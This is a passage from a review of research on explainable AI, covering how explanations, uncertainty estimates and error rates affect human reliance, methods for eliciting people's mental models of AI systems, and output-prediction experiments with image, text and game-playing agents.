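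*Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) proves a related result about the alien's opposite, an ideal reasoner who knows exactly how inputs, outputs and explanations relate to the truth. An explanation doesn't help this reasoner either, because it is derived from an input and an output that the reasoner has already used in full. Explanations can therefore help only people in between, who know something about the task but miss some of the information in the input.

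Guo and colleagues also reanalysed two earlier experiments. In one, participants tried to spot fake hotel reviews. Highlighting the words that mattered to the model raised their accuracy by about 10 percentage points, and highlighting random words raised it by about 7, so most of the benefit seems to have come from something other than the information in the highlighting. In the other experiment, participants judged whether product reviews were positive, and explanations made almost no difference. These participants were already using most of the information the explanations could have given them.

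### The Wizard-of-Oz experiments

Chen and colleagues also ran experiments in which they invented the outputs of a supposed AI system, a method known as "Wizard of Oz". Each of the 242 participants judged whether eight people earned more than $50,000 a year. The profiles gave only education and age, and described either someone in their mid-twenties with a master's degree or someone in their late forties with a middle-school education. Participants saw the system's answer and which of the two features had supposedly mattered more. The researchers kept 106 of the participants from using any knowledge of the task by renaming the features "A" and "B" and replacing the values with numbers such as 0.85.

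The clearest result comes from 70 participants who believed that education matters more than age and that income rises with both. They agreed with the system 90.7% of the time when it gave the answer they would expect and highlighted education, and 83.6% of the time when it gave the same answer but highlighted age. Only the explanation had changed, so it must have caused the difference. Agreement fell to between 22% and 25% when the answer was unexpected, but Chen and colleagues acknowledge that people might have rejected those answers even without an explanation.

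The paper also reports that people without task knowledge agreed with the system more often than the others did (70.6% of the time compared with 54.3%). This result is doubtful because the figures in the paper's appendix average only about 45% for the group without task knowledge, who saw renamed features, and that would reverse the comparison.

Chen and colleagues state that the experiments "do not directly substantiate" their theorems but regard them as strong supporting evidence. That seems too generous, because the experiments measured agreement, and a person can agree more often without getting any better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Agreement also does not prove reliance. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) notes that researchers cannot infer reliance when a person's own first answer already matches the advice, and participants in Chen and colleagues' experiments never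 gave a first answer. The experiments do show that people's existing beliefs affect how they respond to an explanation. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) cites the theoretical work as a reason to avoid images when testing whether people understand a model, since participants bring so many intuitions to them.

### Uncertainty estimates

The second theorem depends on what counts as the model's answer. A bare "will repay" doesn't show whether the model's probability was 51% or 99%. If the probabilities are well calibrated, so that about 51% of answers given with 51% confidence are right, even Ana can use them to see which outputs are more likely to be wrong. They don't give her a better answer than the model's, because an answer with 51% confidence is still more likely to be right than wrong, but she could send the doubtful applications to somebody who knows more about lending. So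 the theorem's claim about errors is safest when the person already has these probabilities.

*Beyond Accuracy* (2025) shows mathematically that people can make better decisions with the less accurate of two models if its confidence scores better separate right answers from wrong ones.

People do not always use such information well. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports a test on 122 questions where a model had low confidence. Showing participants the model's two best candidate answers raised their accuracy by 17.4 percentage points when the model was right, but by a statistically insignificant 5.3 points when it was wrong. In Ben's terms, the hit rate was not far above the false-alarm rate, since participants rejected the model's suggestion in 39% of the cases where it was wrong and 23% of those where it was right.

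### Track records

A track record compares past outputs with what happened, so it contains information about f that an explanation of the model lacks. Chen and colleagues suggest adding error rates to explanations.

An overall error rate helps people decide whether to rely on the model, but not in which cases. *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2024), a study of AI lie detection, concludes that a rational person who learns how accurate a system is would rely on it more if they had wrongly thought it less accurate than themselves. Telling Ana that the model is 90% accurate would correct her belief that it is always right, but she still wouldn't know which 10 applicants it was wrong about.

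Error rates for particular groups of items are closer to what Ben knows. Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, tested such rates with 225 participants who spotted fake reviews, labelled satellite images or identified birds. Each participant judged 30 items with help from a simulated AI. The AI was right on 95% of the 20 ordinary items, 40% of one group of five difficult items and 20% of another. Some participants saw a warning on the difficult items, such as "the model is 20% accurate for this type of instance".

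With the warnings, participants were more accurate than people working without AI in the review and bird tasks, but not in the satellite task. In all three tasks, their overall accuracy was not significantly higher than that of people who had the AI without warnings. The warnings helped participants correct the AI on two similar species of woodpecker, but made no significant difference on the difficult items in the review task. Cabrera and colleagues suggest that participants knew the AI was probably wrong but not whether to overrule it. Yet a review is either genuine or fake, so in the group of reviews where the AI did worse, participants could have been right 80% of the time by reversing its answer, without knowing anything about hotel reviews.

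The review task shows that people can fail to use information that is sufficient in principle. With 10 species of bird to choose from, people can't correct a wrong answer by reversing it, so they need task knowledge to find the right one.

How much a person can add also depends on whether they make the same mistakes as the AI. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (Byun and Wilder, 2026) proves that if the AI tends to err where the person does not, the person can use a strategy that guarantees some improvement, even when they are unsure how good the AI's information is.

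### Facts about the training data

Knowing facts about the training data can also help people predict where a model will fail. Chen and colleagues discuss a model for detecting fake hotel reviews that treated the word "Chicago" as a sign of a fake. Paid workers had written the fake reviews, all about Chicago hotels, and people who invent a stay tend to leave out details such as the street or neighbourhood. A person who knows this can see why the word was useful in that dataset, and can expect the model to misjudge an honest guest who simply writes that they loved Chicago.

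The theorem covers only explanations made from the model alone, so it does not cover this kind of information. It also does not cover an explanation that shows Ana similar past applicants and whether they repaid, because their repayment records are facts about f.

The theorems also concern a person's understanding of one case at a time, but someone who sees many outputs and learns which were wrong can gradually build knowledge like Ben's. The three functions fit classification best, where each input has one right answer. When someone asks a language model for a summary, many answers are acceptable and many others are partly wrong. Chen and colleagues say that defining g and z for such tasks needs substantial further work.

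## Drawing out mental models: interviews, diagrams, self-explanation and questionnaires

Counting Ana's correct predictions shows how well she can reproduce the outputs of the bank's model, but not what she believes about the model or why she assumes it is never wrong. To learn that, a researcher has to draw out her mental model. Psychologists have long done this with students and machine operators, and Hoffman and colleagues collected these methods in 2018 for researchers who study AI systems. The revised version, *Measures for explainable AI* (2023), acknowledges that people may not be able to tell a researcher everything they understand about a system, though they can tell a good deal with enough structure and guidance.

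### Getting people to talk

In a think-aloud task, the hiring manager works through some rankings and says whatever she is thinking. This gives the researcher a record of her reasoning as it happens, including beliefs she might not think to mention in an interview, but the researcher has to transcribe and analyse hours of speech. *Micro-entries* (Block and Ragan, 2020) points out that people tend to stop talking when a task becomes demanding. The record is therefore likely to be least complete for the hard cases, where the researcher most wants to know what she is thinking.

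In the original form of the method, the researcher only reminds a silent participant to keep talking. Many researchers now also ask questions during the task. The answers fill gaps, but they depend heavily on how well the researcher words the questions. A manager who had no idea why the system ranked April in tenth place may invent a reason because the researcher asked for one.

Retrospection avoids interrupting the participant, because she finishes the task before describing her reasoning, perhaps while watching a video of herself. The researcher can also ask probe questions from Hoffman and colleagues' list, such as what the main steps of the algorithm are, or whether she can imagine situations in which it would give wrong answers. The second is a direct question about failure anticipation. The weakness of retrospection is that people forget what they thought or make it sound more orderly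 than it was, and they may describe what they believe now as what they believed all along.

In self-explanation, also called teach-back, the manager explains the system in her own words, as if to a new colleague. Researchers can then compare her account with an expert's. But many experiments in education have shown that explaining something helps people learn it, so she may understand the system better after the test than before. Although this is useful in training, it means that a group that explained the system in an experiment no longer represents ordinary users who never did.

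### Sorting, choosing, finding mistakes and drawing

Other methods require less talking. In card sorting, participants group cards that name the concepts in a domain, such as "test score", "university" and "work experience", by how similar they seem. The groups show which concepts a participant associates, but little about how she thinks the processes work. If the manager groups "test score" with "university", she may think that the system treats them alike, that one affects the other, or just that both have to do with education.

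In the nearest-neighbour task, the participant picks the explanation or diagram closest to what she believes. The task is quick, and well-chosen options can reveal a lot. Block and Ragan describe an experiment by Hardiman and colleagues in which physics students read a problem and chose which other problem they would solve in the most similar way. Some alternatives resembled the first problem only on the surface and others used the same physical principle, so a student's choice showed which kind of similarity they had noticed. The method cannot detect a belief the researcher didn't think to offer. People may also recognise a good explanation without being able to produce one.

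In the glitch detector method, the researcher plants mistakes in an explanation of the system and asks participants to find them. (This differs from error detection, which concerns the system's outputs.) If the explanation falsely says that the system studies applicants' photographs and a manager doesn't notice, the manager probably has a gap in their understanding of what the system uses. The method tests only the points where the researcher planted mistakes, and some participants explain the mistakes away. Psychologists call arguments that protect an oversimplified picture "knowledge shields".

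ShadowBox Lite, a short version of a training method by Gary Klein and Joseph Borders, also starts from a finished explanation. The participant lists what is right and helpful about it and what is wrong or problematic, then compares her list with an expert's. This takes far less time than a full interview, but it may not bring out the whole mental model, and the participant has just read an explanation she might never have come up with.

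Diagrams show most fully how a person thinks the parts of a system connect. In a concept map, participants draw concepts as boxes and join them with lines labelled with any relation, such as "causes" or "comes before". Researchers can then compare the map with an expert's. Drawing a good map takes time and some practice, so someone who understands the system may still draw a poor one if they have never made one before.

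Hoffman and colleagues also list prediction tasks, in which participants predict what a system will do. They recommend asking for a reason and a confidence rating with each prediction.

### Scoring an explanation of cruise control

Most of these methods produce sentences or drawings, which researchers have to turn into numbers before they can compare people. Hoffman and colleagues show how to do this, using the question "How does a car's cruise control work?" as an example.

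In the expert's explanation, a control unit detects the rotation of the drive shaft from a magnet mounted on it and calculates the car's speed. The unit controls an electric motor connected to the accelerator linkage, and the cruise control adjusts the engine speed until it is disengaged. Hoffman and colleagues count ten concepts (such as "car speed"), seven relations (such as "mounted on") and six propositions, which are statements that join concepts by a relation. They spell out only two of the propositions, but the text divides naturally into these six:

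1. The magnet is mounted on the drive shaft.
2. The control unit detects the shaft's rotation.
3. The control unit calculates the car's speed.
4. The control unit controls an electric motor.
5. The motor is connected to the accelerator linkage.
6. The cruise control adjusts the engine speed until it is disengaged.

A participant's score is the share of the expert's concepts, relations and propositions that appear in the participant's account. Suppose a driver says, "It has to know how fast the car is going, and it has to work the accelerator." A strict scorer would credit only the third proposition, for a score of 17%. A lenient scorer might decide that working the accelerator also covers the fourth and fifth, for a score of 50%. Researchers therefore need written rules for what counts as a match, and a second person to check the scoring.

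Hoffman and colleagues say only that the percentage "can suggest" how complete a mental model is, and it doesn't account for false beliefs. If Dana adds that the cruise control will brake when the car in front slows down, which ordinary cruise control will not do, she loses no points, even though that belief could cause a crash. Another driver could state all six propositions and score 100% while holding the same false belief, because the expert's explanation doesn't mention traffic. To measure whether drivers know when they can't rely on cruise control, the researcher has to include its limits in the expert's explanation.

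### The illusion of explanatory depth

A simpler approach is to ask people how well they understand the system, but people tend to think they understand a mechanism better than their explanations show. Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil named this the illusion of explanatory depth in 2002, after twelve studies. In the basic design, participants rated on a seven-point scale how well they understood everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets. They then wrote step-by-step explanations of how some of these devices work and rated their understanding again, this time lower.

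The illusion was stronger for mechanisms than for facts such as the names of capital cities, procedures such as baking, or the plots of films. If writing an explanation simply made people more modest, it would have lowered all of these ratings about equally. Rozenblit and Keil also found the illusion for natural phenomena such as tides and rainbows, and later researchers found it for social matters such as voting. *The Feasibility of Folk Science* (Keil, 2010) reviews such work and describes laypeople's explanations as coarse and full of gaps, but adds that professional scientists may not be so different.

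Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, list four causes that psychologists have proposed:

- People overestimate how well they will remember what they have observed.
- They can name the parts of a device and take this for knowing how the parts work together.
- They cannot easily tell when an explanation is complete, whereas anyone can tell whether they have named the capital of France.
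- They rarely practise explaining complicated things, so they seldom find out that they can't.

Chromik and colleagues then tested whether explanations of an AI system produce the illusion too. Their participants had little expertise in AI and played private lenders on a lending website. They saw 16 loan requests, each with a prediction of how likely the borrower was to miss a payment. The predictions came from a real model, a random forest, which combined the votes of 100 decision trees and was right on about 83% of the cases held back from training. Shading showed how much each of seven features, such as education or credit history, contributed to the prediction, as measured by its Shapley value. The researchers watched 40 people work with this display and then ran the study online with 107 more. In both studies, participants rated their understanding of the model before and after a test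 of it. As with the zips and toilets, their ratings fell after the test.

The shading seems well suited to producing the second of the four causes. It shows participants which features the model uses and how much each one counted in each case, so they can name the parts. But in a random forest, the effect of one feature can depend on the others. Credit history might decide one request and hardly matter in the next, and 16 shaded examples don't reveal the rule behind this. Warren and colleagues also reported the illusion in 2023, with an AI system that predicted whether a person was over the legal alcohol limit for driving.

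Researchers can reduce the problem by asking people to explain the system and then rate their understanding again. The second rating is probably more accurate than the first, but it is still a self-assessment. Researchers can't tell from either rating which parts of a person's mental model are wrong.

### Freezing the task

Pilots and control-room operators need to know what a system is doing now as well as how it works. A pilot may be able to describe exactly how an autopilot works and still not have noticed that it has switched modes. This pilot lacks what the engineer Mica Endsley calls situation awareness. Her 1995 account divides it into three levels: perceiving what is going on around you, understanding what it means, and projecting what will happen next. In an approach to land, these might be reading the rate of descent, realising that it is too fast, and seeing that the aircraft will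 come down short of the runway.

Endsley had already proposed a way to measure this in 1988, the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique. The researcher stops a simulation at a moment the operator cannot predict and blanks the displays. The operator answers questions about the current situation and what is about to happen, and the researcher checks the answers against the simulator's record. Because operators answer immediately, they have little time to forget or reinterpret what happened. The questions also have right answers, so feeling well informed does not raise an operator's score. However, the method requires a task that can be paused, and asking a pilot about altitude may lead them to watch the altimeter more closely afterwards.

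Researchers have paused AI systems in a similar way. *Measures for explainable AI* describes a group of studies in which participants watched a replay of a strategy game between two software agents. Every few decisions, the researchers stopped the replay and asked what an agent would do next. They then resumed it, stopped it again, and asked what the agent had done and why. In one experiment, participants also described what they thought were the agent's reasoning errors. Pausing ties each belief to a particular decision, which an interview at the end can't do reliably.

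### A questionnaire for felt predictability

Endsley's levels also inspired a questionnaire, the Subjective Information Processing Awareness (SIPA) scale, which has two items each on how transparent, understandable and predictable a system seems. Schuff, Adel and Vu thought predictability deserved its own scale, and built one with unusual care in *Perceived System Predictability* (2026).

The researchers first asked 20 online workers what "understanding an AI system" meant to them, and most mentioned predictability unprompted. They drafted 60 items from these interviews and 20 more. Six experts rated the items for relevance and clarity, and 25 members of the public restated them in their own words and explained their ratings, which exposed confusing wording. That left 12 items, which the researchers cut to six after a study with 200 participants. People rate their agreement with statements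 such as "I can tell which responses the system will likely give" from 1 to 7, and their score is the average.

A system might seem unpredictable either because a person has seen too few of its outputs or because it behaves partly at random, and the scale covers both reasons. Dice are an example of the second, since even someone who knows everything about them can't predict the next throw. Two items deal with each reason and two with predictability overall. People hardly distinguished the three, whose scores correlated at about 0.9, so a single average is enough for most purposes.

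To test the scale, Schuff and colleagues showed the 200 participants a made-up classifier that sorted coloured shapes into classes A and B. The five versions differed in how many examples people saw and how consistent the classifier was. Scores differed between versions as expected, and the version accounted for about a quarter of their variation.

A second study, with 200 people, compared how well participants felt they could predict a system's output with how well they actually could. The system was a simple program that judged restaurant reviews by adding up scores for the words in them. Participants first saw 20 examples of its output, half of them wrong. The program had recognisable faults, such as mishandling contractions and negation, and it classified "Wasn't good..." as positive. Participants then predicted its output for new sentences and filled in the scale.

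People's scores on the scale had a correlation of 0.05 with how well they predicted, so the scores accounted for about a quarter of one percent of the differences in prediction. Schuff and colleagues also fitted a statistical model that allowed for curved relationships and adjusted for factors such as trust and the time people took. In that model, people who felt more able to predict did somewhat better, and people who trusted the system more did worse. This suggests that the feeling contains some information, but an auditor who has only a user's score can't use it to tell whether that user predicts well.

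Two comparisons in the same study show that people's sense of their ability to predict can differ from their actual ability. Some participants saw the importance of each word as a coloured heatmap, and others saw the same numbers as a bar chart. The heatmap made people feel better able to predict than the bar chart, but there was no significant difference in how well they predicted. Another 50 people saw word scores with random noise added. They predicted less well but did not feel any less able to predict.

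Schuff and colleagues suspect that the illusion of explanatory depth explains why people noticed inconsistency with the coloured shapes but not with the reviews. Anyone can tell whether a review is friendly, and participants may have mistaken this for knowing how the program would judge it. They had no prior opinions about whether an orange triangle belongs in class A. If this is right, people's feeling that they can predict a system will be least reliable when they know the subject well, as many professionals who use AI systems do.

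### How mental models change

A test at the end of a session captures only a person's final mental model. Hiring managers keep using their system for months, and their beliefs about it in the tenth week may be very different from those in the first. The order of their experiences can matter too. In an experiment by Nourani and colleagues, people who saw a system's strengths first made more errors with it than people who saw its weaknesses first, but ended up with a more accurate mental model.

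Block and Ragan compared methods by whether they record changes over time and whether they prompt people to reflect. Having people pick the explanation closest to their own usually does neither. Interviews prompt reflection but leave the order of events unclear. Diaries do both. So do "microgenetic" studies, in which developmental psychologists test children often enough to observe the moment a child learns something new.

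Block and Ragan derive what they call micro-entries from these two methods. While people work with a system, a panel at the side of the screen repeatedly prompts them to say what pattern they notice and how they would explain it. The software timestamps each entry, and people can revise old entries, so researchers can see both the old belief and the new one.

In their example, an invented user named Shelly inspects an image classifier. Looking at what it has learned about the tench, a freshwater fish, she finds parts of the network that respond to fingers and human faces. At 14 minutes she wonders whether tench are people or fish. At 20 minutes she suggests that the training photographs show anglers holding up their catch. An interview at the end might have recorded only this conclusion, whereas the entries also show what led her to it. The conclusion is useful because anyone who reaches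 it can expect the classifier to have trouble with a photograph of a tench that nobody is holding.

Hoffman, Jalaeian and colleagues (2023) explain in *Evaluating machine-generated explanations* why seeing a system fail might lead to such changes. An example of failure can rule out some theories of how the system works that examples of success leave open. They therefore rate explanations that include failures above those that only highlight features or show successes.

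Frequent questions interrupt people and may lead them to produce the sort of theory they think the researcher wants. Writing beliefs down also frees memory and prompts people to reconsider them, so people who make micro-entries may come to understand the system better than people who don't. Block and Ragan left the comparison of their method with the others to later research.

### When the methods disagree

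These methods don't always give the same results, so researchers can't simply choose the cheapest. Hoffman and colleagues cite two studies in which the results differed. In a 2002 study by St-Cyr and Burns, participants who drew better diagrams of a system did not make better predictions about it. In Berry and Broadbent's simulated factory, people who controlled the process well had a poor understanding of it.

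Hamid, Moussaoui and colleagues (2024), in *Inclusive Design of AI's Explanations*, studied 69 people with no background in AI as they watched two AI agents play a version of noughts and crosses on a board of 36 squares, where four in a row wins. Before each move, one agent, Blue, estimated its chances of winning and losing for every square, then scored the square by subtracting the chance of losing from the chance of winning. All participants saw charts of these scores. For 35 of them, the designers had improved the display, mainly by adding exact percentages and a list of the five squares Blue had rated highest on its previous move.

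The researchers measured understanding in two ways. First, they sorted participants' written comments into concepts, and Blue's creator decided how many points each concept was worth. Participants earned 15 points for noticing that Blue ignores its opponent's moves and lost 15 for saying, incorrectly, that Blue was learning. Unlike the cruise-control percentage, this scheme penalises false beliefs. Second, participants predicted 17 of Blue's moves, and the researchers used Blue's own scores to calculate how far off each prediction was.

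| | Original display | Improved display |
|---|---|---|
| Average concept score (higher is better) | 109 | 129 |
| Average prediction error (lower is better) | 0.113 | 0.126 |

People with the improved display described Blue better and, if anything, predicted it worse. Neither difference is well established. The difference in description is statistically significant only because Hamid and colleagues used a one-sided test, because earlier work had led them to expect an improvement. The difference in prediction narrowly fails the ordinary two-sided test, as the difference in description would have. The concept score also counts every mention, so participants who made the same correct remark five times earned five times the points. Some of the difference in description may therefore reflect how much people wrote.

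One move shows how an explanation could have both effects. In the first game, the other agent's reply changed the position so much that Blue's next choice was not on the list of its previous favourites. The right square was predicted by 20 of 34 people with the original display but only eight of 35 with the improved one, ten of whom chose from the outdated list. People had learned from the list that Blue goes by its scores, which is true and earned them points, but they were also tempted to reuse old scores. Hamid and colleagues compare this to the difference between knowing facts about something and knowing how to do it, which usually takes practice.

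Prediction tests also have faults, so their results shouldn't automatically override those of other methods. Dodge and Burnett (2020), in *Position*, describe an earlier game study in which participants had time for only 14 predictions in two hours. Nearly everyone got some of these right and almost no one got others right, with or without explanations. Questions that easy or that hard do little to distinguish people who understand the system from people who don't.

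Hamid and colleagues would have recommended the new display to everyone if they had collected only the comments, and might have advised against it if they had collected only the predictions. Which measure to use depends on what the explanation is for. They argue that prediction matters less when people need to describe an agent, as their participants did, and much more when people are deciding whether to let it play on their behalf.

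*Measures for explainable AI* recommends using more than one method. To save work, it suggests interviewing a representative group of 10 to 12 participants in depth. If those with better mental models also perform better, later studies can measure performance alone. But a group this small provides weak evidence for dropping the interviews. With 12 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.58 to be statistically distinguishable from zero, so the study could easily miss a moderate link or suggest one that isn't there.

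The order of the methods also matters because several of them teach people about the system. A researcher who wants to know whether the hiring manager expects trouble with unusual résumés should first ask her an open question about what the system gets wrong, then have her predict some rankings, and only then show her an expert's explanation. If she sees the explanation first, her later answers will partly reflect what she has just read.

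## Experiments on predicting what a system will output

If a hiring manager is asked to predict a system's next ranking, a careless test can make her seem to understand the system when she doesn't. Researchers have worked out most of the precautions against this in experiments on classifiers, where participants choose from only a few possible outputs.

### The basic design

In the usual experiment, participants first study the same examples of inputs and the model's outputs, but only one group also sees explanations. Everyone then gets new inputs and predicts the model's output for each. A prediction counts as correct if it matches the model's output, even when the model is wrong. For example, if the hiring system would rank an excellent applicant last, a participant who predicts that ranking is correct.

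The standard definitions come from Doshi-Velez and Kim's *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017). In forward simulation, their name for output prediction, a person receives an input and an explanation and must predict the model's output "regardless of the true output". In counterfactual simulation, the person also sees the output and says what would have to change for the model to give a different one. Many later experiments use a variant that is easier to score, in which the researcher changes the input and the participant predicts the new output. For April, the original counterfactual task would be to say what she must change to reach the top five, and the variant would be to predict where she would rank with five more points on the test.

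Doshi-Velez and Kim place these tasks between two other ways to evaluate an explanation. The most demanding is to have specialists use it in their real work, such as doctors making diagnoses. The least demanding involves no people, only a measure such as how few features a model uses. Simulation tests real people on a simplified task, so researchers can recruit the general public and don't have to decide what the explanation is for. But they still have to show that the simplified task captures what matters in the real one, which Doshi-Velez and Kim list as an open problem.

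### Ways to score well without understanding

In the original definition of forward simulation, the person can see the explanation while predicting. This is a problem because many explanations contain the output. A LIME display, for example, can include the probability that the model gives to each answer. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) describes an extreme case in which an attribution method only encodes the output. It might tint every picture red for "wolf" and blue for "husky". Participants would then predict every output correctly without learning anything about how the classifier works.

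Researchers prevent this leakage by hiding the explanations during the test, so that participants have to apply what they learned to new inputs. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, found three earlier studies that had tested people on the same items they had seen explained. In a counterfactual test, the explanation can stay on the screen because it concerns the original input, and participants have to predict the output for a changed one. Hiding explanations makes the test partly a test of memory. Some of Hase and Bansal's participants said they had trouble remembering what they had learned, and Colin and colleagues later let people look back at the most recent examples.

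People can also score well by knowing the subject. One of Hase and Bansal's classifiers judged whether sentences from film reviews were positive, and it was right 81% of the time. Someone who judged each sentence correctly and assumed the classifier agreed would therefore score about 81%. To prevent this, the researchers chose the test items so that the classifier was wrong on half of them, which reduces that person's score to 50%. But the classifier is then wrong far more often on the test than in ordinary use, so the score doesn't show how often a participant would predict it correctly in practice.

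### Film reviews and incomes

Hase and Bansal tested 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. Some took part twice, and the group made 2,166 predictions in total. The researchers used the film-review classifier and a second one that classified people by whether they earned more than $50,000 a year, based on their records.

The study compared five explanation methods. LIME listed the most influential features and their weights. Anchor gave a rule under which the output would almost always stay the same. A third method showed a series of edits that ended in a different output. Prototype showed the most similar case the model had learned from. The fifth method combined the other four.

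In the forward test, participants studied 16 examples without explanations and predicted the outputs for 16 or 32 new inputs. They then studied the same examples with explanations and predicted the outputs for the same new inputs again. The change in their accuracy measured how much the explanations helped.

Before seeing explanations, people correctly predicted 62.7% of outputs for the reviews and 70.7% for the incomes. LIME raised accuracy on incomes by 11.3 percentage points (margin of error 8.8), and Prototype raised accuracy in the counterfactual tests by 9.5 points (margin of error 8.6). No other change was statistically distinguishable from zero, including the one for people who saw all the methods together.

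Even the two successes are modest evidence. Hase and Bansal made 20 comparisons by grouping the same responses once by type of data and once by type of test, and about one in 20 would pass the usual significance threshold by chance even if the explanations had no effect. Colin and colleagues also object that everyone predicted first without explanations and then with them, so people might have improved through practice. Practice probably didn't contribute much, since people who saw explanations from some of the other methods hardly improved.

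One test item shows how a correct explanation can be useless for prediction. The classifier had judged a sentence beginning "A bittersweet film" to be positive, and Anchor gave the single word "bittersweet" as the condition for this. The changed sentence had "teary" instead. Anchor's rule covers only sentences that contain "bittersweet", so it can't be used to predict the output for the changed sentence. The classifier judged that sentence negative, and only 7 of 13 answers across all the methods were right.

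Participants also rated from 1 to 7 how well each explanation showed why the system "thought what it did". For the film reviews, a rating of 5 instead of 4 was associated with a change in accuracy somewhere between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points. Hase and Bansal therefore found no evidence that people can tell which explanations will help them predict. Schuff and colleagues later found much the same with their predictability scale.

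### Huskies, leaves and foxes

Colin and colleagues ran a much larger experiment with image classifiers. They recruited 1,150 people online and analysed the answers of the 723 who passed their checks. Each person saw only one kind of explanation, which removes the objection about practice. Six groups each saw a different attribution method, one group saw no explanations, and a control group saw highlighting that marked eye-catching parts of the picture regardless of the classifier. If any colourful map makes people pay more attention, the control group should also improve.

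Participants went through three sessions. In each, they studied five pictures with the classifier's outputs and then predicted its outputs for seven new pictures, with no explanations in view. The researchers calculated a score they call Utility. With g(X) again standing for the model's output, write h_K(X) for the prediction of a person who has studied K examples with explanations, and h₀(X) for the prediction of someone who has studied the same examples without them. Then

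Utility-K = P(h_K(X) = g(X)) / P(h₀(X) = g(X)),

where P is the share of test pictures on which the prediction matches the output. A score of 1 means that the explanations made no difference. After five husky and wolf pictures, people who had seen explanations from a method called Grad-CAM predicted 77.6% of outputs, and people without explanations predicted 55.7%, so Utility-5 was 1.39. The overall Utility combines the scores after five, ten and 15 examples.

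The three tasks represented three uses of explanations. In the husky and wolf task, the researchers deliberately trained the classifier on biased pictures so that it relied on the background, such as snow or grass. Participants had to discover this. In the leaf task, the classifier separated two plant families that lay people can't tell apart. The last task used a standard network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Participants had to predict whether it would label a picture "red fox" or "kit fox", and the network had mislabelled half of the pictures.

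| | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without explanations, by session | 56%, 66%, 63% | 70%, 77%, 79% | 59%, 62%, 59% |
| Accuracy with the best method, by session | 78%, 86%, 84% | 83%, 89%, 82% | 62%, 60%, 58% |
| Utility of the best method | 1.34 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Utility of the irrelevant highlighting | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

Three of the six methods helped significantly with the huskies and wolves, and three with the leaves. None helped with the foxes. The irrelevant highlighting made little difference in any task, so the gains came from information about the classifier. Colin and colleagues also conclude that a wrong explanation is worse than none, but the leaf result doesn't fit that conclusion.

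Utility is a ratio, so it slightly understates the leaf results. People without explanations already predicted about 75% of the leaf outputs correctly, so the highest possible score was about 1.33. The best method raised accuracy by about 21 percentage points for the huskies and wolves and about 10 for the leaves.

The most useful method also depended on the task. Plain saliency maps were among the worst for the huskies and wolves and among the best for the leaves. Colin and colleagues suggest that these maps show fine details well, such as veins and leaf edges, but break up a large area such as a snowy background into scattered dots.

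### Why no method helped with the foxes

Colin and colleagues tested whether the fox explanations were inaccurate. A common check is to delete the pixels that a method marks as important and see how far the classifier's confidence falls. By this measure, the fox explanations were no less accurate than the others. In the other two tasks, the methods that did best on this check tended to help people least. The researchers also tested whether the maps were too complicated, measured by how well the image files compressed, and found at most a weak link between complexity and how much the maps helped people.

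They favour the explanation that attribution methods show which part of an image a classifier uses, but not which feature of that part. If a map highlights the snow behind a wolf, a participant can guess the rule at once. If it highlights a fox's ears, the rule is less clear, because both kinds of fox have ears and the classifier might be responding to their shape, width or colour. In line with this, the methods helped less when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked more alike.

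That correlation is based on only three tasks, which also differ in other ways. The husky classifier's mistakes followed one simple rule about the background, so 15 pictures were enough to learn it. Nobody knows whether the fox classifier's mistakes follow any rule that a person could learn from 15 pictures. If they don't, a method that also showed "what" might have failed too.

### Scoring predictions when there are many possible outputs

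With two possible outputs, right-or-wrong scoring loses nothing. With more, it treats a near miss like a wild guess.

Koujalgi, Anderson and colleagues (2025), in *How to Measure Human-AI Prediction Accuracy in Explainable AI Systems*, give partial credit based on the system's own preferences. Their main example is the 36-square version of noughts and crosses that Hamid and colleagues also used. Write V(a) for the agent's own score for square a. If the agent plays square a* and the participant predicted square a, then

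loss in value = V(a*) − V(a).

Loss in rank instead counts how many places the predicted square falls below the agent's top choice. The two measures can differ. For one move, the agent valued its best square at 0.2118 and its second best at 0.2009. For the next, the values were 0.2438 and 0.2011. Someone who predicted the second-best square both times would have a loss in rank of 1 each time, but a loss in value of 0.011 for the first move and 0.043 for the next. The first mistake is more excusable because the agent valued the two squares almost equally.

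Koujalgi and colleagues tried this with 86 people, who predicted four moves each. On the four moves, 10, 3, 3 and 80 people named the exact square, so right-or-wrong scoring could hardly distinguish people on any of them. Under partial credit, most people did well on the second and third moves, because they had picked squares that the agent also rated highly. Partial credit also showed a significant difference on the first move between the eight groups, each of which had seen a different set of explanations. One group that had seen two kinds of chart did worse than the rest. This was the only significant difference, and it narrowly passed the usual threshold. A reanalysis of an older study with four possible actions found no significant differences. Koujalgi and colleagues acknowledge that the gain was small, and that no scoring method can separate people who all give the same answer because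 a winning move is obvious.

The finer score can still help researchers find where an explanation works. In *Loss in Value*, Hamid, Dodge and colleagues reanalysed the experiment in which people copied squares from an outdated list of the agent's favourites. Right-or-wrong scoring showed a visible difference between the two displays on one of 17 moves, while loss in value showed a difference on six. The list was a good guide on three of those six, where the game had hardly changed since the previous move, but misled people on the other three, where the game had changed sharply. The researchers identified the six by looking at charts, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

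Partial credit also depends on whose values determine the score. A driverless car might rate swerving left and right as almost equally good. If the score used the car's ratings, a person who predicted the wrong direction would lose almost nothing, even though the difference matters a great deal to a cyclist on the left.

### Rules or weights

These experiments mostly explained one output at a time, but *Rules or Weights?* (Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026) compared two ways to explain a whole model. The models were small neural networks that used six attributes to predict how good a wine was or whether a mushroom was edible. One explanation was a decision tree, with questions such as "is the alcohol above 11?", and the other was a list of weights to multiply by the attributes before adding up the results.

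Each of the study's 340 participants saw trees, weights or a mixture. They each made 40 forward predictions, some with the explanation in view and some from memory. Then, in 40 counterfactual trials, they tried to reverse the network's output by changing one attribute. The trees and weights matched the networks' outputs in 90% of cases, so a person who applied either one perfectly would have predicted 90% of the outputs correctly.

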